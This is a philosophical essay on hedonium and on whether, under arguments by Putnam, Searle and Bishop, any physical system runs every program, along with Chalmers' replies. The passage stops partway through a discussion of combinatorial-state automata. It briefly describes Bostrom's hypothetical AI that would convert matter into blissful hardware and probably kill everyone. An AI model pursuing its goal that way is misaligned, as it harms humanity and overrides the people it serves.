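# Hedonium and the Triviality of Computation: What Counts as Running a Blissful Program

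## What is hedonium, and what does it mean to run a computation?

Hedonium is hypothetical matter organised to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible. Philosophers and futurists use it to work out what some moral theories would recommend to a civilisation with very advanced technology. They usually picture it as computer hardware running a blissful program over and over, and they imagine converting ordinary matter into it on the scale of planets or galaxies. Nobody has made hedonium or drawn up a blueprint for it, as the forum post *illusionists should try to build hedonium* points out.

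The idea of hedonium assumes that running the right program is enough to produce the feeling. It also assumes, less obviously, that there is a fact about which program a lump of matter is running. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical system can be read as running almost any program. If they were right, it is hard to say what converting matter into hedonium would change.

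### Where the idea comes from

Before the word "hedonium" appeared, contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, called the material "orgasmium". In January 2011 they were discussing whether to keep it separate from "utilitronium". One contributor argued that they should, because utilitronium serves whatever its creator wants and need not feel anything. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the word "hedonium" to Carl Shulman's 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* Knutsson (2017) reports that the essay concerned computing hardware optimised for the most pleasure per unit of energy, with "dolorium" as the counterpart for pain.

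In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) gives the fullest description of how such hardware might work. He imagines an AI whose final goal is pleasure. It builds computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To save resources, the AI leaves out everything that pleasure does not need. It might simulate only a mind's reward circuitry, without memory, perception, executive function or language, and it might skip the lower-level details of neurons. It might also replace frequently repeated computations with a lookup table, a stored list of answers, or let many minds share most of their machinery. Each shortcut makes sense only if the simulation still produces pleasure, and in Bostrom's scenario the AI judges that by its own definition of pleasure.

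### Why anyone would want matter converted

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes hedonism as the view that only pleasure and pain matter intrinsically. Hedonistic utilitarians add that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Many also accept the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it. Scale then matters enormously. Forethought's *better futures* (2025) estimates that a galaxy's worth of flourishing could be billions of times as valuable as a future confined to our solar system.

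Together, these ideas make a planet of rock that feels nothing look like a waste. The forum post *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* therefore proposes converting as much of the universe's unthinking matter as possible into hedonium, using self-replicating probes that spread at close to the speed of light. Software suits this project because, as Shulman and Bostrom observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, anyone with the hardware can copy it quickly and exactly.

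Other writers see the same implication and find it alarming. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* presents it as a reason to think that classical utilitarianism might threaten intelligent life. Bostrom noted that human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a superintelligence acting on hedonistic utilitarianism would probably kill everyone. He suggested sparing the Milky Way and letting the other galaxies become hedonium. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) that this is worse by utilitarian standards than it sounds. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way, and sparing it forgoes an astronomical amount of pleasure. Häggström would also prefer to spare it, but he doubts that this preference is consistent with giving morality great weight. Carlsmith, who is not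 a hedonist, thinks people are too quick to sneer at the pleasure itself, which might be nothing like a drugged rat's.

Writers also disagree about what the maximiser should maximise. Shulman measured pleasure per joule or per computation, while Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defines hedonium by pleasure per kilogram and second. These measures could favour different designs. Knutsson raises the more basic objection that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure is. One candidate is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasantness that a subject can detect. But a device built to accumulate these differences could get a huge score without very great pleasure, which might strike us as cheating. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to compare designs, but it arises only once a design produces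 some pleasure, and the trouble with computation starts before that.

### From feelings to programs

The experience in question is phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be in the state. A machine that reported bliss without feeling it would therefore not be hedonium. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which a system has when information is available to it for reasoning, report and action.

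Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. A conscious system might have only experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two theories of what pleasant experiences have in common. According to the distinctive feeling theory, they all contain one particular sensation. In Bramble's version, this sensation permeates the experience and can be too faint to notice. According to the hedonic tone theory, which Kagan proposed, pleasantness is more like volume, which every sound has but which is not a further sound. The choice between these theories would matter to a designer of hedonium, because if pleasure is a tone, there must be some experience that has it.

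Functionalism connects pleasure and pain to programs. It is the view that a state is a pain or a pleasure because of its causal role: what causes it, what behaviour it leads to, and how it interacts with other states. Chandaria and colleagues give the example of a heart, which is a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that running the right computation is enough for having a given experience. A functionalist can reject this narrower view. For example, a biological functionalist might hold that the role of pain includes its effects on hormones and on the body's regulation of itself, and that no amount of data processing fills that role.

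The usual hedonium plan depends on the narrower view, that running the right computation is enough to produce pleasure. Bostrom's AI builds computronium and performs "computations that instantiate pleasurable experiences", and its work is wasted if the pleasure depends on anything else. But the definition of hedonium does not mention computers. Someone who thought that only living tissue could feel might still want to fill the universe with vats of nerve cells that feel pleasure, and puzzles about what a rock computes would not directly affect that plan.

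Chandaria and colleagues break the usual case for computational functionalism into three claims, each open to dispute: that the brain's relevant dynamics are computable in principle, that hardware we could physically build could run the simulation, and that the simulation would preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. *Two flavors of computational functionalism* separates a theoretical version, on which a perfect atom-by-atom simulation of a brain would be conscious, from a practical one, on which a coarser simulation using Earth-sized computing resources would be enough. Its author tentatively thinks computational functionalism is false. Bostrom's AI depends on something close to the practical version, because it saves resources by leaving out detail.

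Even if a program can feel pleasure, the stripped-down design might not. The *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) includes a proposal, drawn from work by Butlin and by Dickinson and Balleine, that pleasure and displeasure are an interface between motivation and cognition. On this proposal, a system represents how valuable various outcomes are and how its actions affect which outcomes occur, and combines the two to work out the expected value of each action. Pleasure and displeasure supply the values. If this is right, an AI that deleted executive function to save power might also delete the pleasure.

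In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, and the median estimate was a 90% chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably favours people who take the idea seriously. Respondents could also think such systems are possible without accepting computational functionalism, since a computer might be conscious because of how its hardware is built rather than because of its program.

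Even if we grant that some computations feel like something, and that some feel wonderful, we still have to determine which physical systems run the blissful ones. Putnam's and Searle's arguments bear on that question.

### A toy machine

The mathematics of computation deals with abstract objects. We can prove what a given abstract machine will do, but we have no theorem about whether a particular physical object is such a machine. Implementation is what philosophers call the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that it runs.

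A small example helps. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. This one has four states and reads an input, 0 or 1, at every step:

| Current state | Next state on input 1 | Next state on input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | D |
| B | C | D |
| C | A | D |
| D | D | D |

On input 1, the toy machine cycles from state A to B to C and back to A. On input 0, it moves to D, where it stays whatever the input. The machine stands in for a blissful program, which would be vastly larger, and there is no reason to think the toy itself feels anything.

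A trace is the sequence of states a machine goes through in one run. If the toy machine starts in A and receives the inputs 1, 1, 1, its trace is A, B, C, A. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the trace is A, B, D, D. A trace contains much less information than the table. The first run never uses the right-hand column or the bottom row of the table, so a simpler machine that had no state D and could only cycle through A, B and C would produce the same trace.

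We need a mapping to connect the table with a physical object. A mapping is a rule that assigns physical states of the object to states of the automaton. An engineer might build the toy machine from a circuit with two wires and let A be "both voltages low", B be "first low, second high", and so on. The mapping has to group many physical states together, because physical quantities generally vary continuously and the automaton has only four states. "Low", for example, covers a range of voltages.

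What does it take, then, for the circuit to run the program? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces one of the earliest answers to Putnam's papers of the 1960s. Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. On this account a system runs a computation just in case two conditions hold:

- There is a mapping from the system's physical states, or from groups of them, to the states of the computation.
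- The physical steps mirror the computational ones. If the computation goes from s1 to s2, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to s1, it next goes into one that maps to s2.

Inputs also need a mapping, *g*, which assigns an input *g*(*x*) to an outside condition *x*, just as *f* assigns an automaton state *f*(*p*) to a physical state *p*. If δ is the rule in the table, then whenever the system is in *p* under condition *x* and goes into *p′*, *f*(*p′*) must equal δ(*f*(*p*), *g*(*x*)).

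A working circuit passes this test, and so does a stone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stone in the morning sun whose temperature climbs from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If sunshine counts as input 1, and we map T to A, T+1 to B, T+2 to C and T+3 to A again, then all three steps obey the table, so on the simple mapping account the stone runs the toy machine during that part of the morning. It never receives input 0, and a temperature it never reaches can stand for D. The encyclopedia itself maps T and T+2 to state 0, and T+1 and T+3 to state 1, which makes the stone a two-state device that flips back and forth. On this account, the same warming counts as running two different programs, depending on the mapping.

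The simple mapping account cannot distinguish between a stone that can be described as running a program and one that actually runs it, because on this account running a program is just fitting the description. The distinction is sound in general. An astronomer's software can model the planets, for example, but it doesn't follow that the planets compute. Putnam and Searle concluded that every sufficiently complex physical system runs every computation in a broad class. Philosophers call arguments for conclusions like this triviality arguments.

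The obvious remedy is to allow only reasonable mappings, but then someone has to say what makes a mapping reasonable. A commenter on *Two flavors of computational functionalism* illustrates the difficulty with sand trickling through someone's fingers, which probably counts, under some absurd mapping, as testing whether a number is prime. The commenter adds that people who think consciousness is not a well-defined matter of fact can ignore the problem, but it is pressing for those who think that consciousness is such a fact and that it depends on what a system computes. Anyone who wants to convert galaxies into blissful hardware holds both views.

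### Three possible verdicts

Converting matter into hedonium is pointless if all matter runs every blissful program, because a stone would already be running whatever program the probes came to install.

The goal of making hedonium is ill-defined if no fact settles what a system runs. This problem is easy to confuse with pointlessness, since both can start from the stone and its two mappings. If every mapping counts, the stone definitely runs both programs, though that answer is unwelcome. If being mappable is not enough, and nothing about the stone makes either mapping the right one, there is no answer, and nobody could succeed or fail in carrying out the instruction "Make this matter run the blissful program."

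The plan is under-specified if there is a fact about which program a machine is running, but that fact depends on physical conditions the plan has not stated. Conversion might then be possible, and a well-built machine might meet the conditions while the stone did not. But an order to run the program on as little energy as possible would be incomplete, because a lookup table or a set of shared circuits might save energy by breaking the condition that made the program run. To avoid all three verdicts, a plan would have to state what physical conditions make it true that a machine is running one program and not another.

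## How do Putnam and Searle conclude that a rock runs every program?

The stone in the morning sun ran the toy machine because someone picked a convenient quantity, its temperature, and relabelled the values. Putnam and Searle thought that much the same method works for nearly any object and nearly any program. Searle asserted this and gave an example, as Ian Hinckfuss had before him, while Putnam published a proof.

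### A pail of water and a wall

In the 1970s, the philosopher Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water sitting in the sun. According to Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Hinckfuss pointed out that the pail has the functional organisation of a human being if we sort the water's states suitably. Water has plenty of molecular states to sort, but the example gives no reason to believe that a suitable sorting exists. William Lycan, who discussed the pail in print in 1981, read the example more cautiously: the water might, by chance, take on a human's functional organisation for a while. That would be a rare coincidence in one pail, whereas a triviality argument needs nearly every pail to have that organisation all the time.

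Searle uses a wall as his example in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 2002), the text of a lecture first published in 1990. He started from the idea that the same program can run on very different materials. Ned Block had described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested that pigeons could peck their way through a computation. Searle observed that nobody says you can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer only needs something we can treat as 0s and 1s, and we can treat anything that way. He concluded that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run every program, including any that a brain runs.

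Searle did not identify the pattern or prove that it exists. His general claim also changed between versions. In the lecture, he wrote that for any program, *some* sufficiently complex object implements it under some description. Anyone who believes in ordinary computers can accept this, since the object might be a computer. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he claimed this of *any* sufficiently complex object, and only this version implies that the wall runs WordStar.

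The philosopher Jack Copeland supplied the missing proof in *What is computation?* (1996). He treats computing as a relation between an object and a formal specification of a machine and its program. What he called "Searle's theorem" states that the parts of any object with enough distinguishable parts can be labelled so that any given specification is true of it.

In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz (1998) explains how the proof works. Someone runs WordStar on a real computer and records what each register, or small storage location, contains at every step. They then choose a region of the wall for each register and label it with the recorded contents, one interval after another. If a register held 1, 0, 0, 1, its region is labelled 1, 0, 0, 1 in four successive intervals. Every statement about how the registers change is then true of the wall for as long as the recording lasts.

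Copeland thought this discredited the labels. He objected that the real machine had done all the computing, that the labels were added afterwards and covered only the recorded period, and that they did not settle what the wall would have done in other circumstances. Scheutz agrees that something must have gone wrong, since walls are not sold as computers.

The mathematician Max Newman made a similar point in 1928 in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that all we can know about the physical world is its structure, meaning how things are related and not what they are like in themselves. Newman replied that we can organise any collection of things to have any given structure, as long as it has the right number of members. For example, three pebbles form a cycle if we list the pairs (first, second), (second, third) and (third, first) and call the list a relation. Someone who knows only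 the world's structure therefore knows little more than how many things are in it. Copeland's theorem likewise requires almost nothing of the wall except that it have enough parts. Both results depend on counting any list as a relation or a labelling.

### Putnam's proof

In the 1960s Putnam argued that mental states are computational states, which many different materials could realise, and he did much to establish this view. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, read his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* as a public repudiation of it. On their reading, the flexibility that had made functionalism attractive also made it far too easy for a physical system to count as computing.

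The proof is in the book's appendix. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes the theorem, which is essentially that in any period of time, every ordinary open system goes through any number of steps of any finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs. "Open" means exposed to outside influences, as a rock is to light and gravity. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument in detail before criticising it.

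Putnam's argument starts from the premise that an open physical system is never in the same total state twice. A total state specifies every physical detail of the system. Putnam reasoned that every such system receives electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks, so something about it is always changing. Chalmers suspects that the signals might sometimes cancel out and let a system repeat a state. He accepts the premise anyway, because the theorem would be remarkable even if it held only for systems that never repeat.

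Next, we divide a period into as many intervals as the run has states. Let's watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:06 and use six one-minute intervals. We'll call the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute s1, the set for the second s2, and so on up to s6. These sets are Putnam's interval states. Since no total state ever recurs, the sets do not overlap, and the rock is in exactly one interval state at any moment.

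The next step is to work out the automaton's sequence of states. If the toy machine starts in A and its input stays at 1, its trace is A, B, C, A, B, C. With the input held constant, it behaves like the simpler machine that can only cycle through A, B and C. That machine has no inputs, so the theorem applies to it.

The last step is to group the interval states using "or" and map each group to a state of the toy machine. The rock counts as being in A when it is in s1 or s4, in B when it is in s2 or s5, and in C when it is in s3 or s6. Its states now follow the machine's table at each of the five steps. For example, when the rock goes from s4 to s5, it goes from A to B, as the table requires.

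We can also map the same six minutes to a different program. This "misery" program has two states, P and Q, each of which leads to the other. It stands in for a vast program of suffering, just as the toy machine stands in for a blissful one. This time, we map "s1 or s3 or s5" to P and "s2 or s4 or s6" to Q.

| Time | Interval state | Toy machine | Misery program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s1 | A | P |
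| 12:01–12:02 | s2 | B | Q |
| 12:02–12:03 | s3 | C | P |
| 12:03–12:04 | s4 | A | Q |
| 12:04–12:05 | s5 | B | P |
| 12:05–12:06 | s6 | C | Q |

The rock is exactly the same in the last two columns. Each of A, B and C coincides once with P and once with Q, so we can't infer the rock's state in one program from its state in the other.

A longer program fits into the same six minutes if the intervals are shorter. For a run of a billion steps, each interval lasts 360 billionths of a second. The rock doesn't have to be large, either. Searle required a big wall and Copeland required many parts, but Putnam used states of the whole object, which changes over time and so provides as many different states as he needed.

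Chalmers thinks the proof uses one fixed mapping, so objecting that the mapping changes from minute to minute misreads it. He takes s1 to be a fixed set of physical conditions, and the clock only helps us pick it out. If the rock could somehow return to one of those conditions next week, it would be in A again.

Others object that "s1 or s4" is an unnatural grouping. It does look like one, but engineers also group many physical states together when they call a range of voltages "low". Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that would rule out the rock, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

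Putnam also wanted to show that being in A *causes* the rock to go into B. He imagined a mathematically omniscient being who knows the laws of nature, the rock's state and surroundings at one moment, and all the influences that reach the rock afterwards. This being could deduce everything the rock does next, including that it goes into B. But that shows only that B follows given everything that actually happened to the rock. Chalmers replies that a system runs a program only if it also *would* have followed the program had things gone differently.

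### Machines with inputs and outputs

A chess computer has to respond to moves, which a rock does not do. Putnam accepted that we are not free to map inputs and outputs however we like. For machines that have them, he argued for the weaker claim that any system with the right input and output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour.

The construction is nearly the same as before. For each physical state the system passes through, we write down which state the automaton would be in at that step, given the inputs so far. We then use "or" to join all the physical states matched to the same automaton state. The inner states fit because we chose the groups that way, and we assumed at the start that the outputs fit.

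Chalmers uses two machines to illustrate how broadly Putnam's result applies. The first outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The second tests whether the number is prime, but outputs 0 at every step and 0 at the end, whatever the answer. Nobody could tell them apart by their outputs. We would normally say that only the second tests for primes, but Putnam's result implies that the first does too.

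This threatened functionalism because functionalists had meant to improve on behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. They thought that two beings could behave alike and still differ mentally, because different processes might connect the same inputs to the same outputs. If anything with the right behaviour runs all of those processes at once, two beings that behave alike can't differ in this way. This is why Putnam said that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!"

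Shagrir points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition* (2012) that this leaves very little difference between a rock and a person. Both perform the same internal computations, so the rock lacks a mind only because it lacks suitable sense organs and muscles. Some functionalists would count any physical event as an input or output if it plays the right role. On their view, even that difference disappears, and the rock again implements every program.

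Putnam's weaker result, for systems with inputs and outputs, does little to exempt hedonium. The minds Bostrom imagined have no perception or language, and a block of hardware that repeats one blissful program may need no inputs or outputs. If so, it falls under Putnam's first theorem, as any rock does.

### Dancing with pixies

In *Dancing with Pixies* (2002), Mark Bishop, a critic of the idea that computers could be conscious, turned Putnam's theorem into an argument about experience. His argument requires only a claim about single runs, not the claim that every rock runs every automaton in full. He introduces it with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless a brake stops it. If we don't know when the brake will be on, a diagram of the wheel's possible behaviour branches at every step. Once we fix the position of the brake for the whole period, the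 diagram shrinks to a single line of states. Holding the toy machine's input at 1 had the same effect, since the machine could then never reach D.

Bishop next imagines a robot whose program is supposed to give it experiences. We switch it on, record everything its sensors pick up, and later switch it off. His argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that running the program on those inputs was enough for the robot's experiences.
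2. Given the inputs, the program went through one definite sequence of computational states.
3. Under a mapping like Putnam's, any open system goes through the same sequence. (Bishop's example is a simple counter that never shows the same number twice.)
4. So any open system has the robot's experiences.

The conclusion is that there are conscious minds, which Bishop calls "pixies", in every object around us. Bishop considers this absurd and therefore rejects the supposition in step 1, which makes the argument a *reductio ad absurdum*. It applies to any experience, not only pleasant or neutral ones, and Bishop (2009) develops it further in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*. Bishop and Nasuto say that clouds, rivers and the economy would also be conscious. Shagrir applies Putnam's theorem to his own brain, which would implement infinitely many functional organisations, so it seems that he should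 have all possible minds.

Douglas Hofstadter objected that we can draw up such a mapping only after the program has run, and that this is not science. Bishop replies that even in a real computer, somebody has to decide that 5 volts means "true", and that if we ran the robot again on the same inputs, we would know its sequence of states in advance. Bishop seems right that the timing doesn't matter, because the simple mapping account requires only that a mapping exist, whenever anyone writes it down. But the engineer's rule about 5 volts will still work tomorrow, while the rock's mapping is useless after 12:06 because, by Putnam's own premise, the rock never returns to any of the states in it.

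Another objection, which came out of a discussion with the mathematician Peter Fletcher, is that a machine recognises a word only if it would have reacted differently to other words. Going through the right states on one occasion is therefore not enough. Bishop allows that this may be true of recognising and understanding but denies that it is true of feeling. His argument depends on that denial, because step 3 gives the rock only the robot's sequence of states. If experience requires anything more, step 4 does not follow.

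### What would happen to hedonium

If Bishop's reasoning is valid and we still accept computational functionalism, then every lump of matter already contains all the bliss and agony that any program could produce. Converting rocks into processors would be pointless, since the processors would run both the blissful program and the misery program, just as the rocks had.

Putnam's theorem implies that any open system runs any number of computational steps in any period, so adding hardware would not produce more bliss. A pebble could run as much bliss in a second as a galaxy of processors could in a billion years. It would therefore be impossible to compare designs by their pleasure per unit of energy, as Shulman proposes.

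Preventing suffering would be just as futile. If we switched off a computer that was running a tortured mind, the cooling metal would go on running it under a new mapping. For a computational functionalist, the same would be true of anaesthetising a patient. If the problem is real, it extends beyond hedonium and leaves no point in changing any mind for the sake of how it feels.

### Ways out

One could accept that rocks feel everything. Chalmers calls this an extreme form of panpsychism, the view that mentality is found throughout nature. Panpsychists usually hold a milder view, for example that the basic constituents of matter have some simple mental properties, which would not give a rock the mind of a happy human. The extreme form is hard to believe, and it doesn't help advocates of conversion, who need unconverted matter to lack something that conversion would add.

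Putnam, Searle and Bishop preferred to give up computational functionalism. Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends on how living things maintain themselves through metabolism. They allow that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical organisation, so hedonium might still be possible on their view. But it would not be software, and copying a program onto new hardware would not copy the pleasure.

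Most defenders of computational theories of mind have instead added constraints to the simple mapping account of implementation. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen writers who have responded to the problem, generally in this way, including Chalmers, Copeland and Scheutz. Shagrir gives a good reason for adding constraints that doesn't depend on minds. Computer scientists work hard to find faster algorithms, for instance for factoring large numbers. If a rock implements every algorithm, it is already solving these problems by both the slow and the fast methods, and the computer scientists' work is wasted. Clearly it isn't, so the simple mapping account fails even for ordinary computers.

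I take this to be the best response so far. It means that the rock argument refutes only the combination of computational functionalism with a very permissive account of implementation, not computational functionalism on its own. Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the universal result, but he believed that computation would still exist only relative to an observer, which he considered the deeper problem.

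Finding the right constraints on the mapping has proved difficult. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that Putnam's and Searle's arguments treat each program state as an undivided whole and place few constraints on the mapping. But even a stricter causal account can make implementation trivial. If we place no limits on how we translate between a neural network's physical states and an algorithm's states, then under minimal conditions every neural network implements every algorithm.

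Any constraint that answers Bishop has to distinguish the robot from the rock even though both went through the same sequence of states. It might concern what the rock would have done with other inputs, how its parts are organised, or how complicated the mapping is. The first is the natural place to start, but *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a difficulty: whether a system computes depends partly on what could have happened, while whether it is conscious seems to depend only on what does happen.

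## Does asking what the system would have done rule out the rock?

Between 12:00 and 12:06, Putnam's rock went through A, B, C, A, B, C, as the toy machine does when its input stays at 1. Putnam's proof does not cover what would have happened if a lorry had driven past at 12:02 and shaken the rock, because his interval states contain only the physical conditions that the rock actually passed through. The toy machine's table, by contrast, requires anything in B that receives a 1 to go to C, whatever else is happening nearby.

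Chalmers based his 1996 reply to Putnam on this difference. His requirement, which we can call the counterfactual condition, is that a rule such as "when it is in A, it goes into B" must hold for states and inputs that never arose as well as for those that did.

### What the rock fails to do

The rock's steps are not reliable. It went from B to C only because of the exact light, warmth and gravity that reached it that morning. If the lorry had shaken it, it would probably have entered a total state that belongs to none of the six interval states, so it would have been in no state of the toy machine. Chalmers compares this to the law of gravity. If masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, we would not call that a law.

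Putnam had anticipated a complaint like this. On David Lewis's analysis of causation, A causes B only if B would not have happened without A. To decide what would have happened without A, we have to judge which imaginary situations are most similar to the real one. Putnam thought this notion of similarity was even vaguer than the thing he was trying to explain. Chalmers replies that his condition does not use it. The system must go from A to B in all situations in which it is in A, or perhaps most of them, however similar they are to the real one. The phrase "perhaps most" leaves some room for argument, since every computer fails in some situations, such as when it is smashed with a hammer. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) suggests that what counts as reliable probably varies with the context.

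The rock also matches only a trace. During its six minutes it never had to be in D, so Putnam's method gives D no physical counterpart. We could pick one arbitrarily, as we did for the stone in the morning sun, where D was a temperature it never reached. The table requires anything in D to stay there. As a claim about that morning, this is true only because the stone was never in D. But the counterfactual condition requires that the stone would stay at that temperature if someone heated it that far, and presumably it would cool down again. Chalmers therefore revised the definition of implementation so that the mapping has to cover every state of the automaton, and every transition in the table has to hold, whether or not the system ever uses it.

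Chalmers showed in his 1996 paper how to get around these objections, though they look decisive. According to Sprevak, most people writing on the subject at the time thought they were, and Chalmers himself had written in 1995 that requirements of this kind alone blocked the triviality arguments.

### A rock with a wristwatch

Chalmers repairs Putnam's argument by supposing that the system contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that has as many settings as we need and stays at whichever one we choose. He claims that any system with both runs every inputless automaton, even under the stricter definition.

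We can prove this for the toy machine with its input held at 1. That machine cycles through A, B and C, and if it were ever in D it would stay there. Suppose we strap a clock and a dial to the rock, and write [2, 1] for the state in which the clock is at 2 and the dial is at 1. If the dial starts at 1, the rock goes through [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on. We label these A, B, C, A, B, C, as Putnam did. That leaves D, which we assign to [1, 2], [2, 2], [3, 2] and every other state in which the dial is at 2.

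| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | C | D |
| 4 | A | D |
| 5 | B | D |
| 6 | C | D |

Now every transition holds. The rock is in A whenever it is in [1, 1] or [4, 1], and the next tick takes it from either one to B. If someone had turned the dial to 2 beforehand, the rock would have been in D and stayed there. A passing lorry makes no difference, because the watch keeps ticking.

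The method works for any automaton without inputs. Each new dial setting starts from a state that we have not yet covered, so a machine with *n* states needs at most *n* settings. The only remaining problem is that the clock's last tick has no successor. Chalmers solves this by assuming a clock that never runs out of new states, and he thinks most continuous physical systems probably contain one.

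Most rocks don't need the watch. Chalmers suggests that radioactive decay might serve as a clock and marks on the rock's surface as a dial. Sprevak agrees that nearly every system we care about contains a clock and a dial.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong kind of machine for describing a mind, not that rocks have minds. Without inputs, each state has only one successor, so the machine is just a few lines of states that end in loops. A watch and a dial can supply that much structure. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could go through the same sequence of states as the person without thinking anything.

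This is awkward for hedonium, which may well have no inputs either. If we specify the blissful program only by which overall state follows which, then a rock with a watch attached runs it. The rock also runs the misery program, and it would still have run both if circumstances had been different.

### Inputs and a notebook

Once the toy machine's input can change, the watch is no longer enough. Its hands move from 2 to 3 whatever the input is, so the rock goes from B to C even when the input is 0 and it should go to D. We can't fix this by relabelling, because the same physical state would have to count as C after a 1 and as D after a 0.

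The repair is to make sure that different inputs always leave the system in different physical states. Chalmers calls a part that does this an input memory. It might be a notebook in which someone writes down every input as it arrives. We label each possible page with the state that the toy machine would have reached after those inputs, starting from A:

| Inputs recorded so far | Label |
|---|---|
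| none | A |
| 1 | B |
| 0 | D |
| 1, 1 | C |
| 1, 0 | D |
| 0, 1 | D |
| 0, 0 | D |
| 1, 1, 1 | A |

The notebook now satisfies the counterfactual condition. If it reads "1, 1" and a 0 arrives, it will read "1, 1, 0", which we label D. If a 1 arrives instead, it will read "1, 1, 1", which we label A. Either way the labels follow the table, although the notebook only records its inputs. If some of a program's states can't be reached from the starting state, we would add a dial as before.

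An automaton with outputs is harder to run trivially, because the system has to produce the right outputs too. But Chalmers proves that any system with an input memory and a dial runs *every* automaton that shares its input and output behaviour. So if we attach an input memory and a dial to a device that always outputs 0, it also runs a program that tests for prime numbers and then outputs 0 whatever the result. This brings functionalism very close to behaviourism again. If two people behave alike in all circumstances, and each carries a dial and a video camera that serves as the input memory, they run the same automata and on this view should have the same mental states.

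A lookup table passes for the same reason. Ned Block imagined a giant one, a tree that lists an output for every possible series of inputs. Each series leads to its own place in the tree, so the machine's current place serves as an input memory. A real tree would have to end somewhere, and the transitions would fail at its outer edge. But human lives end too, and Chalmers is already troubled by the implication that even an infinite table would be as conscious as we are.

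The size of such a table is a practical obstacle. With two possible inputs at each step, there are about 10^30 different series of 100 inputs. But Bostrom's AI uses tables only for computations it repeats often, and these might be quite small. If automata of this kind were all that mattered to experience, the AI could replace the working parts with a table without ever reducing the bliss.

Another argument for behaviourism, which Putnam did not mention, starts from a standard theorem that any two finite-state automata with the same input and output behaviour can be reduced to the same simplest automaton. The prime tester and the device that always outputs 0, for example, both reduce to a machine with a single state. Chalmers finds it plausible that if the simpler automaton accounts for a system's behaviour, then the system has its mental properties because it runs the simpler one, and the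 extra structure is irrelevant detail. Two systems that behave alike would then have the same mental properties. To avoid this conclusion, we have to reject either the principle about irrelevant detail or the use of these automata to describe minds.

One might object that nothing the system does depends on what is in the notebook. Chalmers considered requiring every state to be causally relevant, but rejected the automata instead. He was not sure the requirement would work, because the prime tester's long calculations also have no effect on its output, and we still want to say that it is testing for primes.

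### Giving the program separate parts

Each state of the toy machine is a single letter, whereas the state of a brain or computer has many parts, and what each part does next depends on the others. Chalmers defined the combinatorial-state automaton to capture this. Its state is a list of values, [S1, S2, …, Sn], one for each part, and its rule gives each part's new value as a function of all the old values and the input.

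A physical system runs such an automaton if three conditions hold:

- We can divide the system into *n* parts, each in its own region of space.
- There is a mapping from the physical states of each part to the values of the matching part of the automaton.
- For every transition in the rule, if the parts were in physical states that map to the old values and received the matching input, this would cause them to go into states that map to the new values.

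The circuit with two wires is a small example. It represents the toy machine's four states like this:

| State | First wire | Second wire |
|---|---|---|
| A | low | low |
| B | low | high |
| C | high | low |
| D | high | high |

On input 0, both wires go high. On input 1, the first wire takes the second wire's old voltage, while the second goes high if the two wires had matched and low if they hadn't. These rules reproduce the original table exactly, but they also describe how the two wires affect each other.

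Notebooks can't imitate that. Suppose we put one in the left half of the rock to stand for the first wire, and one in the right half to stand for the second. Say the first wire is low and a 1 arrives. If the second wire is low, the first has to stay low, as in the step from A to B. If the second is high, the first has to go high, as in the step from B to C. But the left notebook adds a 1 in both cases, so it ends up in the same physical state, and we can't label that state both low and high.

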